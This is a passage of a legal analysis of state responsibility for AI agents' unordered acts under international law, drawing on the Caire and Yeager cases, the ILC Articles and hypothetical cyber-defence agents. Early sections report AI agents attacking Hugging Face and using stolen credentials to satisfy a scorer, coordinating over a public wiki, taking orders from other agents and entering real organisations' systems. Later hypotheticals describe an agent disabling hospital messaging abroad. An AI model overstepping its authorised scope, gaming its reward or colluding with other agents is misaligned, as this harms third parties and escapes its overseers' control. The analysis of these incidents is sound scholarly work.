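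The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that a fourth incident, from January, came to light only in August. Anthropic's scan of about 481 million transcripts found all four incidents again and no others as serious. The same outside partner had built all four tests. In its assessment of 9 September, Anthropic explained that Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet.

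Human error plays a much larger part here than in the OpenAI case. A model that attacks a real company because it believes the company is fictional has made a factual mistake, and its operators gave it the false information. But Anthropic did not blame the configuration alone. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* quotes the company as also blaming "motivated reasoning" and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a goal. If Claude reasoned its way past signs that the systems were real, the error explains how it reached them but not why it continued. The incidents are best classed as mixed, since human error made them possible and the model did not stop when it should have.

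The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported another case on 4 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes it as a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet by Claude Mythos 5 during the institute's own cybersecurity testing. The researchers had deliberately given the model internet access and disabled its safeguards, so its actions cannot be attributed to a faulty connection. The institute found that the model had not escaped its closed environment and had caused no real-world harm.

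### The incidents compared

| Incident | Goal given | Act nobody ordered | Human decisions before and after | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Exploit a test program through one specified flaw | Attacking Hugging Face and using strangers' accounts | OpenAI switched off safeguards and resumed testing after earlier warnings; it later shut down the research model | Theft of credentials, private code and data |
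| German wiki | Probably technical test questions | Using a public wiki to exchange messages | OpenAI ran agents that could reach the site; officials reportedly knew for weeks before publication | More than 15,000 unwanted edits |
| Anthropic's tests | Win fictional hacking exercises | Entering real organisations' systems | A configuration error left the tests online; Anthropic later searched its records and disclosed the cases | Unauthorised access to three organisations |
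| UK AI Security Institute | Complete a cybersecurity test | Unauthorised actions on the live internet | Researchers allowed internet access without safeguards; the institute then published the case | None found |

The Hugging Face intrusion is the clearest evidence that current agents widen their scope, and it shows how this happens. When an obstacle blocked the assigned route, the agents used something within reach to get around it. The same happened in the spreadsheet task in May. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to use the message board on harder tasks and when they had more computing effort available. Once they could communicate, hundreds of agents could use what one had discovered, and that agent's requests began to work like orders. McFarland's distinction between limits that someone has built and limits that operators merely assume fits these events well. OpenAI had built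 a barrier around its agents but had only assumed that they would stay isolated from one another inside it.

It is much less clear how often this happens. Anthropic's first count is about one run in 23,500, but most of those runs probably had no route to the internet, so the figure is a poor guide to what Claude would do if it had one. The share of OpenAI's long-standing message-board users that joined the attack overstates the frequency, because those agents had already left their assigned task. Both companies were also testing hacking ability without the usual safeguards. A government that deployed an agent for offensive or defensive cyber operations might well remove some of the same safeguards, since they would block the work it wanted done.

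OpenAI and Anthropic are private companies, and a private company's conduct does not ordinarily count as the act of a state. But if the British institute is a state organ, as its place in government suggests, its decision to test Claude Mythos 5 on the live internet was an act of the United Kingdom, even though an American company made the model and no researcher chose its particular actions. A foreign government could complain only if one of those actions affected its rights. The finding of no harm would not rule out a complaint, but the government would have to identify the obligation and show which action breached it.

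## The Caire case and the rule on officials who exceed their orders

Tribunals have long rejected the defence that nobody ordered an official to do what he did. The best-known case, Caire, concerned the killing of a French citizen in Mexico City during the Mexican Revolution, and lawyers who write about autonomous software still rely on it. A government in the British institute's position might answer a foreign complaint with a similar defence, saying that nobody had told the model to do what it did.

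### The killing of Jean-Baptiste Caire

Caire ran a boarding house. According to Haataja, members of Mexico's armed forces tried to extort money from him and failed. They later took him to their barracks, stripped him, and eventually killed him at another location. France brought the case before a mixed claims commission, a tribunal the two governments had created to settle such claims. The commission decided the case on 7 June 1929.

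*Case Digest* (2023) describes the issue as whether Mexico was responsible for soldiers who acted without orders, or even against "the wishes of their commanding officers", and whose conduct had nothing to do with the revolution. Lawyers at the time disagreed about whether a state was responsible only if it was itself at fault, for instance by supervising its troops badly. The commission decided that Mexico was responsible even without any fault of its own. *Jean-Baptiste Caire Case* (1930), a law report from the period, lists the decision under "Absolute Responsibility and Responsibility Based on Fault". A state is responsible for what its officials do in that role, even if their superiors did nothing wrong.

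The commission also required a connection between the killing and the army, so Mexico was not responsible for every crime committed by a soldier. It found that connection in the officers' uniforms and in the barracks where they took Caire, which ordinary robbers demanding the same money could not have used. The officers therefore appeared to be acting for the state, even if they were defying orders.

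### Articles 4 and 7

The Articles on State Responsibility contain the same reasoning in general form. Under Article 4, the conduct of any state organ is an act of the state, whatever the organ's function or rank, so a corporal's conduct counts as much as a minister's. National law usually identifies the organs, but a state cannot avoid responsibility for a body that acts as an organ in practice by denying it that status. Chen and colleagues imagine a government that forms a team from a private security company and public bodies to manage a cyber emergency, and keeps full authority over its work. The team could be a state organ even if national law does not recognise it as one.

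Under the International Law Commission's Article 7, the conduct of an organ remains an act of the state "even if it exceeds its authority or contravenes instructions", provided that the organ acts in its official capacity. The same applies to a private body that the law has empowered to exercise governmental authority, such as a company that runs a prison.

Without this rule, a state could escape responsibility by ordering its forces not to break international law and then treating each violation as the private act of whoever committed it. Chen and colleagues say the rule's purpose is to prevent this.

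The International Law Commission's commentary also gives a practical reason for the rule, taken from an argument Spain made in the 1890s. Spain said that in most cases nobody could prove whether an agent had acted on orders. A victim's government rarely knows what a commander told his men, and the commander's government has little reason to help it find out. Under Article 7, attribution does not depend on whether the agent followed orders, so the injured state can establish it without seeing them.

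### Official and private capacity

Acts that an official carries out in a purely private capacity do not count as acts of the state. The Iran-United States Claims Tribunal's *Partial Award* (1987) in Yeager v Iran applied this limit to two incidents at Tehran's airport. Kenneth Yeager, an American, worked in Tehran for Bell Helicopter until the Iranian revolution. On 3 January 1979 he paid an Iran Air agent an extra 20,000 rials, about $284, to get his daughter onto a flight for which he held a confirmed ticket. When he and his wife left the country in February, Revolutionary Guards searched them and took $1,466 in cash.

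The tribunal held Iran responsible for the cash but not for the ticket money. The guards were doing the work of customs, immigration and security officers, so they were acting as organs of the new government or at least on its behalf. The airline agent seemed to have acted only for personal profit, and nothing indicated that he had passed the payment on, so his act was private even if the government controlled Iran Air.

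The tribunal's reasoning is hard to reconcile with Caire, where the officers who killed Caire had also wanted money for themselves. The tribunal repeated the International Law Commission's view that a private act stays private even if the official uses means supplied by the state, yet in Caire the use of the barracks counted against Mexico. The two decisions are easier to reconcile if the test is whether the official used a power that comes with public office. Soldiers can detain people and customs officers can search them, but an airline agent who charges twice for a seat is abusing a position that any private airline could have given him.

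An official can also act privately without being motivated by greed. *Recent Opinions of the General Claims Commission United States and Mexico* describes the Gordon case, in which two Mexican officers at a fort were practising shooting for their own amusement. They put the target on a low wall without noticing a ship beyond it, and some of their shots injured an American engineer on board. The majority of the commission rejected the claim because the shooting was a private enterprise and Mexico had taken adequate steps to prosecute the officers. If the same shots had gone astray during an official exercise, the injury would have been much harder to call private, even though it would still have been unintended.

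The *Tallinn Manual* applies the distinction to computer operations. If a member of a state's cyber unit carries out unlawful operations in defiance of orders, the operations are still acts of the state, but crimes that the member uses their access to the unit's systems to commit for private gain are not. Chen and colleagues give a similar example, in which a state is responsible when its military cyber officer uses official infrastructure to disable another country's power grid without authorisation.

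Without a visible uniform, observers have more trouble telling whether an official acted in an official or private capacity. Haataja imagines an official who secretly alters Stuxnet to attack a nuclear facility in a third country and to disrupt an Iranian company that competes with the official's family business. The attack on the company has an obvious private motive, but its victims would see only the program. Haataja suggests that servers and other infrastructure associated with a particular state can serve as the uniform, so both attacks would probably look official.

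This answer is reasonable, but it relies heavily on appearances. Haataja also quotes the international lawyer Kimberley Trapp, who observes that secret agents often look like private citizens, so nobody could say they acted under visible state authority. If appearance were the only test, a state could avoid responsibility by disguising its agents well. It makes more sense to treat appearance as one way to show official capacity and the agent's actual duties as another. An intelligence officer who carries out a covert operation as part of the job is then acting officially, even if perfectly disguised.

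### Applying the rule to a learning system

If a human member of the defence ministry's staff had shut down the foreign server to protect the ministry's network, the shutdown would have been an act of the state, even if that person had been instructed to stay inside the network. The *Tallinn Manual* describes a closely parallel case, in which a government authorises a company to defend the government's networks by passive measures only, and the company hacks back at the attackers. The company's conduct is still attributable to the state because hacking back was incidental to the defence the state had entrusted to it.

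Germany takes the same view of partly unauthorised operations. In its 2021 position, which CCDCOE reproduces, Germany reasons that if a state is responsible for an operation wholly beyond its officials' authority, it must also be responsible when only part of the operation exceeds that authority. When the scope of an operation widens, usually only part of it is unauthorised. In the ministry's case, it had authorised the defence of its network but not the move against the neighbour's server.

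Another part of the Yeager case shows that general warnings do little to help a state avoid responsibility. On 13 February 1979, two Revolutionary Guards gave Yeager and his wife 30 minutes to pack and took them to a hotel. The couple then had to leave the country. Iran argued that its new government had been unable to control extremist revolutionary groups. The government had called for more discipline, but the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal found these calls too general to count as effective control. It held that Iran could not both tolerate the guards' exercise of governmental authority and deny responsibility for the wrongs they committed. An instruction telling a learning system to respect foreign networks would be a similar warning, unless someone had also built a barrier to enforce it.

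The tribunal gave Iran the chance to show that it could not control the guards. The same argument would be weaker from a state whose software had learned something unexpected. The guards had grown out of neighbourhood committees during a revolution, and their formal status was still uncertain, whereas a ministry chooses its software, gives it access and switches it on. Article 7 contains no exception for a regular state organ that proves hard to control, and it would be odd to create one for equipment the state could have left switched off.

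The analogy has a weakness, however, because in all these cases a human being decided on the act. The officers chose to kill Caire and the guards chose to take Yeager's money, even if nobody in their governments wanted them to. Caire rules out the defence that superiors did not order the act. A state that deployed a learning system would argue instead that no person decided on the act, and the commission had no reason to consider that argument.

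The wording of Article 7 reflects the same assumption, since it requires an "organ, person or entity" to act in an official capacity. Lawyers disagree on whether a machine could itself be an organ. The more common view is that it is a tool, in which case Article 7 applies only to the people using it. Haataja therefore asks whether the official, not the software, exceeded their authority.

If an officer switches on the ministry's system under proper orders, the officer has not exceeded any authority, so Article 7 is not needed. Article 4 makes the deployment an act of the state, and the shutdown is attributable as a result of the deployment if the two are closely enough connected. Article 7 is needed if the officer had no permission to deploy the system, or had removed a limit that the orders required. It may therefore be least useful in the case for which people most often cite it, in which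 everyone followed orders and the software did something nobody had ordered.

### A program without a private life

A program has no private interests to pursue and no time off duty. Taken literally, this could mean that everything it does is official, because it has no private capacity in which to act. It could equally mean that the idea of official capacity is meaningless for a program, so Article 7 cannot apply to it directly.

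A badly designed reward does not give a learning system a private interest in the sense that matters to Article 7. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to satisfy an automatic scorer, which was not what OpenAI wanted from the test. If a government's agents did the same, the state could compare them to the Iran Air agent, who served himself and not his employer. The comparison is weak because the airline had not offered its agent the extra payment, whereas the people who build a learning system also set up the scores and rewards that shape its behaviour.

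But the state should not be responsible for everything its software does. Suppose an intruder takes control of the ministry's system and uses it to attack a hospital abroad. The program still has no private motive, but the attack is the intruder's, and it would be strange to call it an official act of the ministry. The ministry might be responsible for its own omission in leaving the system unprotected.

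Applying the test to the people in charge of the system avoids both problems. If an officer directs the system against a relative's competitor, the usual exception for private acts can apply. If an officer deploys it to defend the ministry, the deployment is official, even if the software pursues that purpose in an unwelcome way. The Gordon case supports this approach, since the commission considered why the officers were shooting rather than where the bullets went.

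The exception for acts in a private capacity may not exist in an international armed conflict. Article 91 of the First Additional Protocol makes a party responsible for "all acts committed by persons forming part of its armed forces", and some lawyers read this as including private crimes. On that reading, a state could not escape responsibility by arguing that a soldier acted privately. The article refers to persons, however, so it does not make a program a member of the armed forces.

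### What Article 7 leaves open

Under Article 7, an official's conduct in office counts as the state's own even if the state did not order it or had forbidden it. The article does not determine whether a particular step by a learning system is part of that conduct. It also does not cover private groups that a state merely instructs, directs or controls, whose excesses fall under Article 8.

It also leaves the injured state to identify the operator. In Yeager, the tribunal required "reasonable certainty" about who the actors were and how they were associated with the state. The tribunal relied on the word of Yeager's landlord, the men's arm bands, and the fact that a group of Revolutionary Guards had taken over the hotel the day before. Once it was satisfied that such guards were working for the government in operations the government must have known about, it required Iran to produce evidence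 to the contrary.

A similar shift in the burden of proof would help the neighbouring state, because the ministry holds the system's logs. But the neighbour would first have to link the operation to the ministry, and a valid password in a server log is much weaker evidence than an armed man at the door. The tribunal's approach would be most useful if the ministry then admitted the system was its own but claimed that an intruder had been controlling it.

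Article 7 does not decide whether the act broke a rule. According to the commentary, an organ's disregard of its instructions does not prevent attribution, but it may be relevant to breach. If the ministry had to take reasonable care, an enforced ban on contact with foreign servers would be evidence in its favour. But if its staff knew that the system had already ignored the ban once and left it running, the ban would show that they had recognised the danger.

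## A state's defensive agent that reactivates dormant code abroad

The following hypothetical case tests the defence that Caire left open, that no person decided on the harmful act.

State A's cyber command, part of its armed forces, deploys a learning agent to protect government networks. One night hostile traffic floods those networks through a telecom operator in State B. The agent reads files it has permission to access and finds a record of dormant code that A's intelligence service hid in the operator's equipment years ago. It switches the code on. The code shuts down part of the operator's network, which stops the hostile traffic but also stops a messaging service that hospitals in B use to summon staff and direct ambulances. Nobody in A ordered or foresaw this, and the officers on duty had never heard of the code.

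In *Two nodes of interaction between AI and the obligation to respect state sovereignty*, a 2026 post on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!, Tsvetelina van Benthem raises almost the same case, asking what follows if a state's defensive AI interferes with another state's sovereignty without the knowledge of the people who deployed it. In this section's case, A and B agree that the agent and the code were both A's and that no intruder controlled either. The only question is whose act the shutdown was.

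Some of the human decisions behind the shutdown are easy to attribute. Intelligence officers hid the code, and officers of the cyber command switched on the agent and gave it access to the old files. All of them belong to state organs, so their conduct is attributable to A under Article 4, even though one service did not know what the other had left behind. B might have complained about the hidden code even if it had stayed dormant. It is harder to determine whether the shutdown itself was also A's act.

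### The argument for a gap

A state cannot act physically, so it acts only through people. Boutin lists the International Law Commission's terms for those people: human beings, agents and representatives, persons, individuals. The Articles also mention groups and entities, but Boutin takes these to be bodies made up of human beings. If that is right, a state can be responsible for a harmful event only if the event originates in something a person did or failed to do.

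No person decided to shut down a service in B. The intelligence officers may have hidden the code to listen to calls or to have it ready for a war, and the cyber command's officers wanted to keep intruders out of their own networks. A's lawyers would add that a state does not answer for everything that follows from an official's decision. If an army lends a lorry to a charity and the charity's driver hits a pedestrian, the loan is an act of the state but the accident is not, because the driver's own conduct comes in between. On this view, the agent's selection of a target likewise breaks the link between the officers' decisions and the shutdown, and because the agent is not a person, its selection is not conduct attributable to A.

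A could also find some support in existing law. Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, found no general framework that makes states responsible for their inanimate objects, only special regimes for such things as space objects and hazardous activities. A could argue that states would not have needed these regimes if they already answered for whatever their machines did. But strict liability for a hazardous activity can arise even if the activity is lawful and the state took care. Such a regime goes beyond ordinary responsibility for wrongful acts, so its existence is only weak evidence of where ordinary responsibility ends.

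Some scholars take this kind of argument seriously. Rohit Gupta's *Who Let the Bots Out* (Verfassungsblog, 2024) discusses Jaemin Lee's view that AI systems may eventually be so far beyond human control that it would be problematic to hold an owner responsible for actions the owner neither knew of nor controlled. Gaeta's *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?* (2024) quotes a similar doubt from A. Guarino, who wondered in 2013 whether the state that created a truly autonomous agent should be responsible if the agent exceeded its tasks and used force.

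Whether a human being performed the conduct depends on how it is described. No human being shut down the service, but several people used an agent to defend the network, and the shutdown happened in the course of that defense. As Boutin points out, the law of state responsibility does not directly address what counts as human conduct. Lawyers used to criminal cases may prefer the narrow description, the shutdown alone, because hacking law assumes that a human intended the break-in, as Sokhansanj observes in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* (2026). State responsibility, however, has no general requirement of intent.

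### The agent as the cyber command's tool

Haataja chooses the broad description, reasoning that software is a tool that people control in advance by programming it, so the link between human and software is "not severed but only modified". Within a state organ, the relevant conduct includes the acts of the officials who bought, designed or programmed the software as well as those who used it. On this account, A is responsible for the shutdown itself, as an effect of using the agent. If State C had hidden the code, hiding it would have been C's act, but A would still be responsible for the shutdown because its agent switched the code on.

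In Haataja's closest example, a state instructs a contractor to sabotage one uranium enrichment plant, and the contractor's software unforeseeably sabotages a plant in a third country as well. Haataja would attribute that damage to the state if, for instance, the contractor had set the software's parameters too loosely, because the software was still serving the mission. A's case is similar in that the means were unforeseen but the goal had not changed.

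Contract law also accepts that people can act through software without approving each step. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites an Australian statute under which a contract between two automated systems is not invalid merely because no person reviewed the individual actions. It also cites a 2024 United Nations model law on attributing such actions to the people who use the systems. A trader whose program buys ten thousand chairs overnight therefore cannot escape the contract merely because nobody chose the chairs. These rules do not bind states in their dealings with each other, but they show that the broad description was not invented for weapons.

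Treating a system as a tool works best when the user directs it at a target. Gaeta observes that a soldier who launches an attack with an autonomous weapon has carried out the attack, even if the weapon malfunctions and hits civilians. A's officers installed a defence at home and launched nothing against anybody, so "using an agent to defend the network" is a strained description of causing an outage at a telecom operator abroad.

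*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) argues that people cannot treat an autonomous system as its operator's instrument if it may have no operator. A's agent does have an operator, the cyber command, which supplies its servers and passwords and decides every day to leave it on. The objection would matter more if the agent had copied itself onto machines outside A's control and kept running after the cyber command had closed the project. Even then, the case would resemble Stuxnet, whose makers could not reach it inside Natanz. Haataja reports that lawyers generally consider Stuxnet a use of force, for which the states behind it would be responsible.

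### Boutin's account of earlier decisions

Where an operator has little influence, Boutin looks to earlier human conduct as the basis for attribution. Her article distinguishes four situations. In the first, the operator has genuine control, for instance when image recognition assists someone who can also see the target, and attribution rests on the operator's conduct. In the second, an operator formally approves a system's recommendations but cannot really assess them, so the decision to adopt the system may be the more relevant conduct. In the third, a system runs by itself after activation, such as an air defence battery in automatic mode, and Boutin relies on the conduct of the military or political leaders who decided to deploy it and set its parameters. She has serious doubts only about the fourth, which concerns possible future systems, perhaps sentient, that "evolve and behave beyond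 human control", because their link to human conduct might be too weak.

Boutin suggests another route to attribution in that last situation and concludes that there is no gap in state responsibility. Gupta therefore misstates her conclusion in writing that she absolves the state of responsibility there. Gaeta reads the last category more broadly than Boutin describes it, as covering any intelligent weapon that operates without the possibility of intervention.

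A's agent most resembles the air defence battery, since officers activated it and left it to run. But such a battery works within narrow parameters, while A's agent went beyond anything its operators had in mind. This difference makes their earlier decisions more important. Before connecting the agent, someone could have blocked its access to the intelligence service's files or tested it on a network that contained similar files. On Boutin's approach, A would be responsible for the shutdown because of those decisions.

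Boutin's article also argues that developing or buying a military system is itself an act of the state, which can breach an obligation before any harm occurs. States must test what they acquire and ask suppliers for information, and Boutin does not accept wilful blindness as an excuse. If A neglected these duties, it would be responsible for careless preparation, which is not the same as being responsible for the shutdown. A may have prepared carefully, in which case this argument would not help B. The duties also come mainly from the law of armed conflict and human rights law, which may not cover an agent that protects office networks in peacetime.

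### Whether attribution requires a cause

Gaeta thinks Boutin is wrong to assume that human conduct must have caused the breach or contributed to it. Roberto Ago wrote that attributing a person's conduct to a state has "nothing to do with a link of natural causality", and the International Law Commission followed him. According to Gaeta, attribution depends on whether the person was performing a function of the state. Defending government networks is plainly such a function, so A's officers acted for A even though they had no plans against B.

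But a claim against A needs both a link between the officers and the state, which Ago was writing about, and a link between what the officers did and what happened in B. If a storm had cut the hospitals' service that night, A would not be responsible just because its agent was running. Pacholska therefore goes too far in writing that nobody need prove a causal link between the physical action and the harm. The International Law Commission's requirement that an event be "sufficiently connected" to the state's conduct describes the second link better.

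In A's case the connection is close. Officers gave the agent its task and access, the agent sent the command, and A's own code carried it out. The Commission's phrase does not require anyone to have foreseen the result. On the original facts, the shutdown was therefore A's act, and B can establish this without a theory of what the agent is.

Gaeta also questions whether Boutin's categories are consistent. If the decision to deploy a system that runs by itself is a sufficient cause today, it is hard to see why it should stop being one when systems become more capable. Boutin could answer that today's deployers set the system's parameters, whereas a future system might act outside them. Deployers would then have less control, but in both cases the harm would not have happened if they had left the system switched off.

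Gaeta also worries that states, which already disclose little about how their armed forces conduct operations, could hide even more if they were allowed to plead that their software had done something inexplicable. This is an argument from consequences, but Spain also argued from consequences for the rule in Article 7.

### Article 8 and the mission test

For systems that have evolved beyond human control, Boutin considers treating the software as an agent under Article 8, which covers people who act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. She has reservations, because this implies that software is an independent agent with a kind of subjectivity. This approach would also make B's claim harder to prove. To show control, B would have to meet the effective control test, which requires that a state direct or control the specific operation and not merely support the group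 that carries it out. Malik and colleagues note that in the Nicaragua case the International Court of Justice found even financing, equipping, selecting targets and planning a whole operation insufficient. They warn against applying this test to a state's own organ.

The test is also hard to apply to software that nobody can call back. Haataja first describes the *Tallinn Manual*'s standard of effective control as including both the ability to cause an operation's activities and the ability to order them to stop. When Haataja later applies the standard to software, either ability is enough, and programming in advance satisfies it. A program cut off from its makers would pass the later version but could fail the earlier one.

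Article 7 does not extend to conduct under Article 8, so when a private actor exceeds its instructions, attribution depends on whether the unauthorised act was "really incidental to the mission" or clearly beyond it. Haataja cites a *Tallinn Manual* example in which a company under a state's effective control has to use a server in a third country because the planned one has become unavailable. Using that server remains part of the operation, but also collecting data there about a business rival would not. The shutdown in B is closer to the change of server, since the agent did it to stop the attack.

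### Whether the agent still pursues its programmed goal

Haataja would go further and treat every step by a software agent as incidental to its mission. Haataja argued in 2021 that software cannot act contrary to its programming and therefore always pursues the goal people gave it. This is true of any computer in the weak sense that its output follows from its program, stored data and input. But that would be just as true if the agent had sent the hospitals' records to a newspaper, so it cannot show that a particular step served the mission. The premise supports this view only if it means that the agent keeps to the goal its operators set.

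The intrusion at Hugging Face contradicts that stronger version. The agents were trying to satisfy an automatic scorer rather than do the task as OpenAI had set it, and many took assignments from other agents. No operator had given them these goals in any ordinary sense.

Even if OpenAI's training rewarded such behaviour, as someone defending the premise could reply, that does not show that the agents stayed within their mission, though it may be a good reason to hold the trainer responsible.

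A's responsibility depends little on the premise. Suppose the cyber command had measured the agent's performance by counting security alerts, and the agent shut down the operator because harmless traffic from B kept setting them off. The shutdown would not have defended anything, but a state organ would still have been using the agent for an official purpose and would have chosen the measure that the agent learned to satisfy. Haataja's account of state organs leads to the same result because it depends on the officials' use of the software. The premise matters more when a private contractor deploys the agent and B must show that the contractor stayed within its instructions.

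### A system that changes its own rules

Pacholska bases responsibility on the commander's authorisation. In an imagined case, a weapon system at a base in a war zone identifies approaching threats. Civilians fleeing an attack run towards the base at night, carrying machetes for protection, and do not heed its warnings. In one version, the system is fully autonomous and fires on them without human confirmation. Pacholska attributes the shooting to the state because the commander chose to employ such a system.

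By the same reasoning, A would be responsible because an officer of the cyber command authorised the agent. Pacholska also treats the commander's decision as the wrongful conduct. Under the law of armed conflict, a commander who cannot foresee that a weapon will engage only lawful targets should not use it. But an officer who authorises a defensive agent after thorough testing might have done nothing wrong.

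Pacholska recognises a version of this problem. It would seem unfair to bring a commander before a military court if a complex weapon had passed its legal review and then malfunctioned in conditions like those of its tests. Pacholska therefore proposes that the law treat systems that can change their own rules of operation beyond a predetermined framework as agents of the state, similar to organs. A would then be responsible for the agent's conduct, and B would not need to show that any officer was at fault.

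The unfairness to the commander is a good reason not to punish the commander, but a weaker reason to change the rules of attribution. A can be responsible even if everyone in the cyber command acted blamelessly, unless the obligation depends on fault. The proposal would matter most where the obligation concerns the quality of a commander's decision.

Its legal basis is also thin. Pacholska relies on the phrase "organs or agents", which the International Law Commission uses frequently, and on a case about the United Nations in which the International Court of Justice defined an agent as "any person through whom it acts". Pacholska accepts that the Court had humans in mind but sees nothing in the definition that prevents applying it to objects. Gupta objects that the absence of a prohibition is not a basis in law. Pacholska presents the idea only as a proposal for what the law should become,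 so B could not rely on it today.

Suppose that A's agent continues learning after deployment. Over several months it detects that alerts fall whenever certain foreign networks are down, and it begins to shut down services abroad before any attack has started. The officers who installed it might not recognise its behaviour. The proposal would add a way to attribute the agent's conduct directly to A, without tracing it to those officers.

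But existing law can reach the same result, because the officers stayed involved after the installation. They kept the agent connected, renewed its passwords, and let it go on learning without testing what it had learned. The longer the agent runs, the less its behaviour reflects the original decision to deploy it, and the more the later decisions to keep it running matter. Some of those decisions will be recent, so A still has human conduct to answer for after the agent's rules change.

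In 2022 Pacholska wrote that fully autonomous weapons did not yet exist and that many military experts considered them pure fantasy. To meet the definition, a system had to satisfy two conditions. It could change its rules beyond a set framework, and nobody could stop it once it had engaged a target. The agents that attacked Hugging Face came close to meeting the first condition when they began treating one another's messages as authorisation. They did not meet the second, since OpenAI was able to shut them down. A state could easily deploy an agent that was similarly unpredictable but could still be switched off.

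### Failing to limit or stop the agent

B could also complain that A's officers failed to close the old files to the agent or build a barrier around it, and perhaps failed to watch it closely enough to stop it. These are failures by people, so they satisfy even a strict requirement of human conduct. But A would then be responsible only for the omission, and only from the time when someone should have acted.

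Suppose the agent switches on the code at 02:10 and the hospitals lose their messaging service within seconds. The duty officers learn of the outage at 02:40, but they leave the code running until 08:00 because the hostile traffic has stopped. No emergency stop could have prevented the first half hour of the outage, so for that period B would have to rely on the deployment or on the earlier failure to set limits. The argument for a gap does not apply to the remaining five hours and twenty minutes, because the officers know about the outage and choose to let it continue.

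Gaeta points out that causation is harder to establish for a failure to act. For a claim about the hours after 02:40, B need only show that A had a working command to stop the code. A claim about the missing barrier is harder to prove, because B would have to show what the agent would have done if the barrier had existed. The agent might have got past it, as OpenAI's agents got past the network controls around them.

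Leaving the code running would not amount to adopting the shutdown. Under Article 11, a state can become responsible for conduct not otherwise attributable to it by acknowledging and adopting it as its own. Haataja explains that the adoption must be explicit and approval or toleration is not enough. Even American officials' remarks linking their country to Stuxnet would not have met this standard. A state can also adopt only part of an operation. For example, A's president might announce that the country had stopped an attack through B's networks but not mention the hospitals. B would not need Article 11, however, because the officers who left the code running belong to a state organ and their inaction is already attributable to A.

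When a system commits violations beyond its mandate, Gupta proposes, as an alternative, holding the state responsible for its omissions. States must not knowingly allow others to use their territory for acts contrary to the rights of other states, and must ensure that activities under their control do not harm other states. These are duties of due diligence, which require a state to take reasonable steps but not to guarantee the result. Gupta accepts that A could plead that it did its best or that nobody could have predicted the agent's behaviour. The rules on cross-border harm also largely concern physical consequences, so they may not cover the loss of a messaging service. Gupta thinks the state would at least have to show that it had domestic regulation in place.

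These duties are valuable when a private person runs the system, but they are a poor substitute for attribution when the state runs it. Relying on them here would treat A as if it had only failed to supervise someone else, although its own cyber command was using the agent for A's purposes. If an officer had switched on the code by hand, the shutdown would have been A's act however careful the officer's superiors had been. A state should not be able to reduce its responsibility by giving the same work to software.

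### If the software had legal personality

A might also try to avoid responsibility by giving the agent legal personality. Its parliament could let the agent own property and appear in court, and A's government could then tell B to sue the agent. Haataja compares this to a state that turns one of its services into a separate company to limit its responsibility. Legal systems have granted some form of personality to ships, temples and idols, so A could do the same for software under its own law.

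Some writers favour such a status for reasons unrelated to helping states. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026) argues that once systems pursue goals and adapt by themselves, responsibility for them becomes formal and "detached from actual decision-making authority". This is a serious objection to blaming an officer who could not have influenced the outcome, but a weaker one to attribution to a state, which is formal even when every actor is human. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* says it would be useful if third parties could hold either an AI agent itself or its owner accountable. A fund in the agent's name might pay the hospitals faster than A's government would, but B's claim against A would remain.

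Haataja concludes that legal personality for the software would not free the state from responsibility, because attribution depends on the software's factual relationship to the state. Even if A denied that the agent was one of its organs, B could argue that the agent was completely dependent on A and merely A's instrument, which is enough under international law to equate it with an organ. B could also argue that A had empowered the agent to exercise governmental authority by putting it in charge of defending military networks.

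Legal personality could even make A's position worse. A's best objection to applying Article 7 directly to the agent is that software is not an organ, person or entity. That objection would be hard to maintain after A's own parliament had declared the agent a person. Haataja adds that the agent's place of registration could help show that it was acting with the state's apparent authority, so A would be creating evidence against itself by registering the agent.

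## Ashley Deeks's three scenarios and the question of breach

The shutdown in State B can be State A's act without being wrongful. Customs officers who search a suitcase act for their state, but they usually break no rule of international law. B must therefore also identify an obligation that the shutdown breached. A's argument that nobody decided on the shutdown is more likely to succeed on breach than on attribution. Michael Schmitt, who edited the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, makes the same distinction in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and the International Law of Sovereignty and Intervention* (2020). He writes that a military unit's operation is its state's act whether or not the unit could have anticipated the consequences, though what the unit anticipated may still matter to breach.

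Ashley Deeks, a University of Virginia law professor who has also advised the US National Security Council, has analyzed the most dangerous version of the problem, in which a machine opens fire. Deeks's three scenarios all involve armed underwater vehicles that choose their own targets, and in each, something happens that the state that deployed them did not want.

### How careful a state has to be

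The United Nations Charter forbids states to use force against one another, with an exception for self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". It does not specify what follows when a state sincerely but wrongly believes it is under attack. That depends on the standard of care, meaning the effort a state must make to comply with a rule for a mistake not to count as a breach. Deeks considers three possible standards.

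Under strict liability, a state that fires in self-defence when nobody was attacking has broken the Charter, however careful it was. Under objective reasonableness, a state complies if it acts in good faith and as a reasonable state would have acted on the same information. Deeks tentatively concludes that states are most likely to accept this standard, although there is little practice to go on. Deeks also proposes a more demanding standard of her own, "abundance of caution".

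For a learning system, most of the required effort comes before deployment. A reasonable state trains the system on enough good data, tests it during development and again in realistic conditions, and reviews its legality as a weapon. Deeks would also require very high confidence in the system's performance, attempts by friendly hackers to break into it, and trial encounters with an opposing system. Deeks prefers to treat these extra checks as part of reasonableness, but offers "abundance of caution" as a fallback in case states refuse.

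Neither standard sets a numerical threshold. Deeks quotes a report by SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, which notes that a weapon might recognise a lawful target in 30, 80 or 100 percent of tests. The report leaves the acceptable rate to be judged case by case.

### The vehicles that sink two warships

In the simplest scenario, a state keeps a fleet of the vehicles at sea indefinitely, ready to launch missiles at the source of any attack. The vehicles have passed the military's standard tests. Two foreign warships then cross the state's territorial sea under the right of innocent passage, which allows foreign ships to pass through coastal waters peacefully. The vehicles malfunction, misclassify the passage as an imminent attack and sink both ships. The developers might trace the malfunction to poor training data, weak testing or excessive sensitivity to threats, or they might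 never find the cause.

This is clearly a wrongful act under strict liability. It may not be one under objective reasonableness if the deploying state took reasonable precautions and the vehicles' error amounts to an honest and reasonable mistake about what the warships were doing. Deeks would make the deploying state prove this, which is sensible because that state has the test records. A reasonable state would also then withdraw the vehicles from service and retest them.

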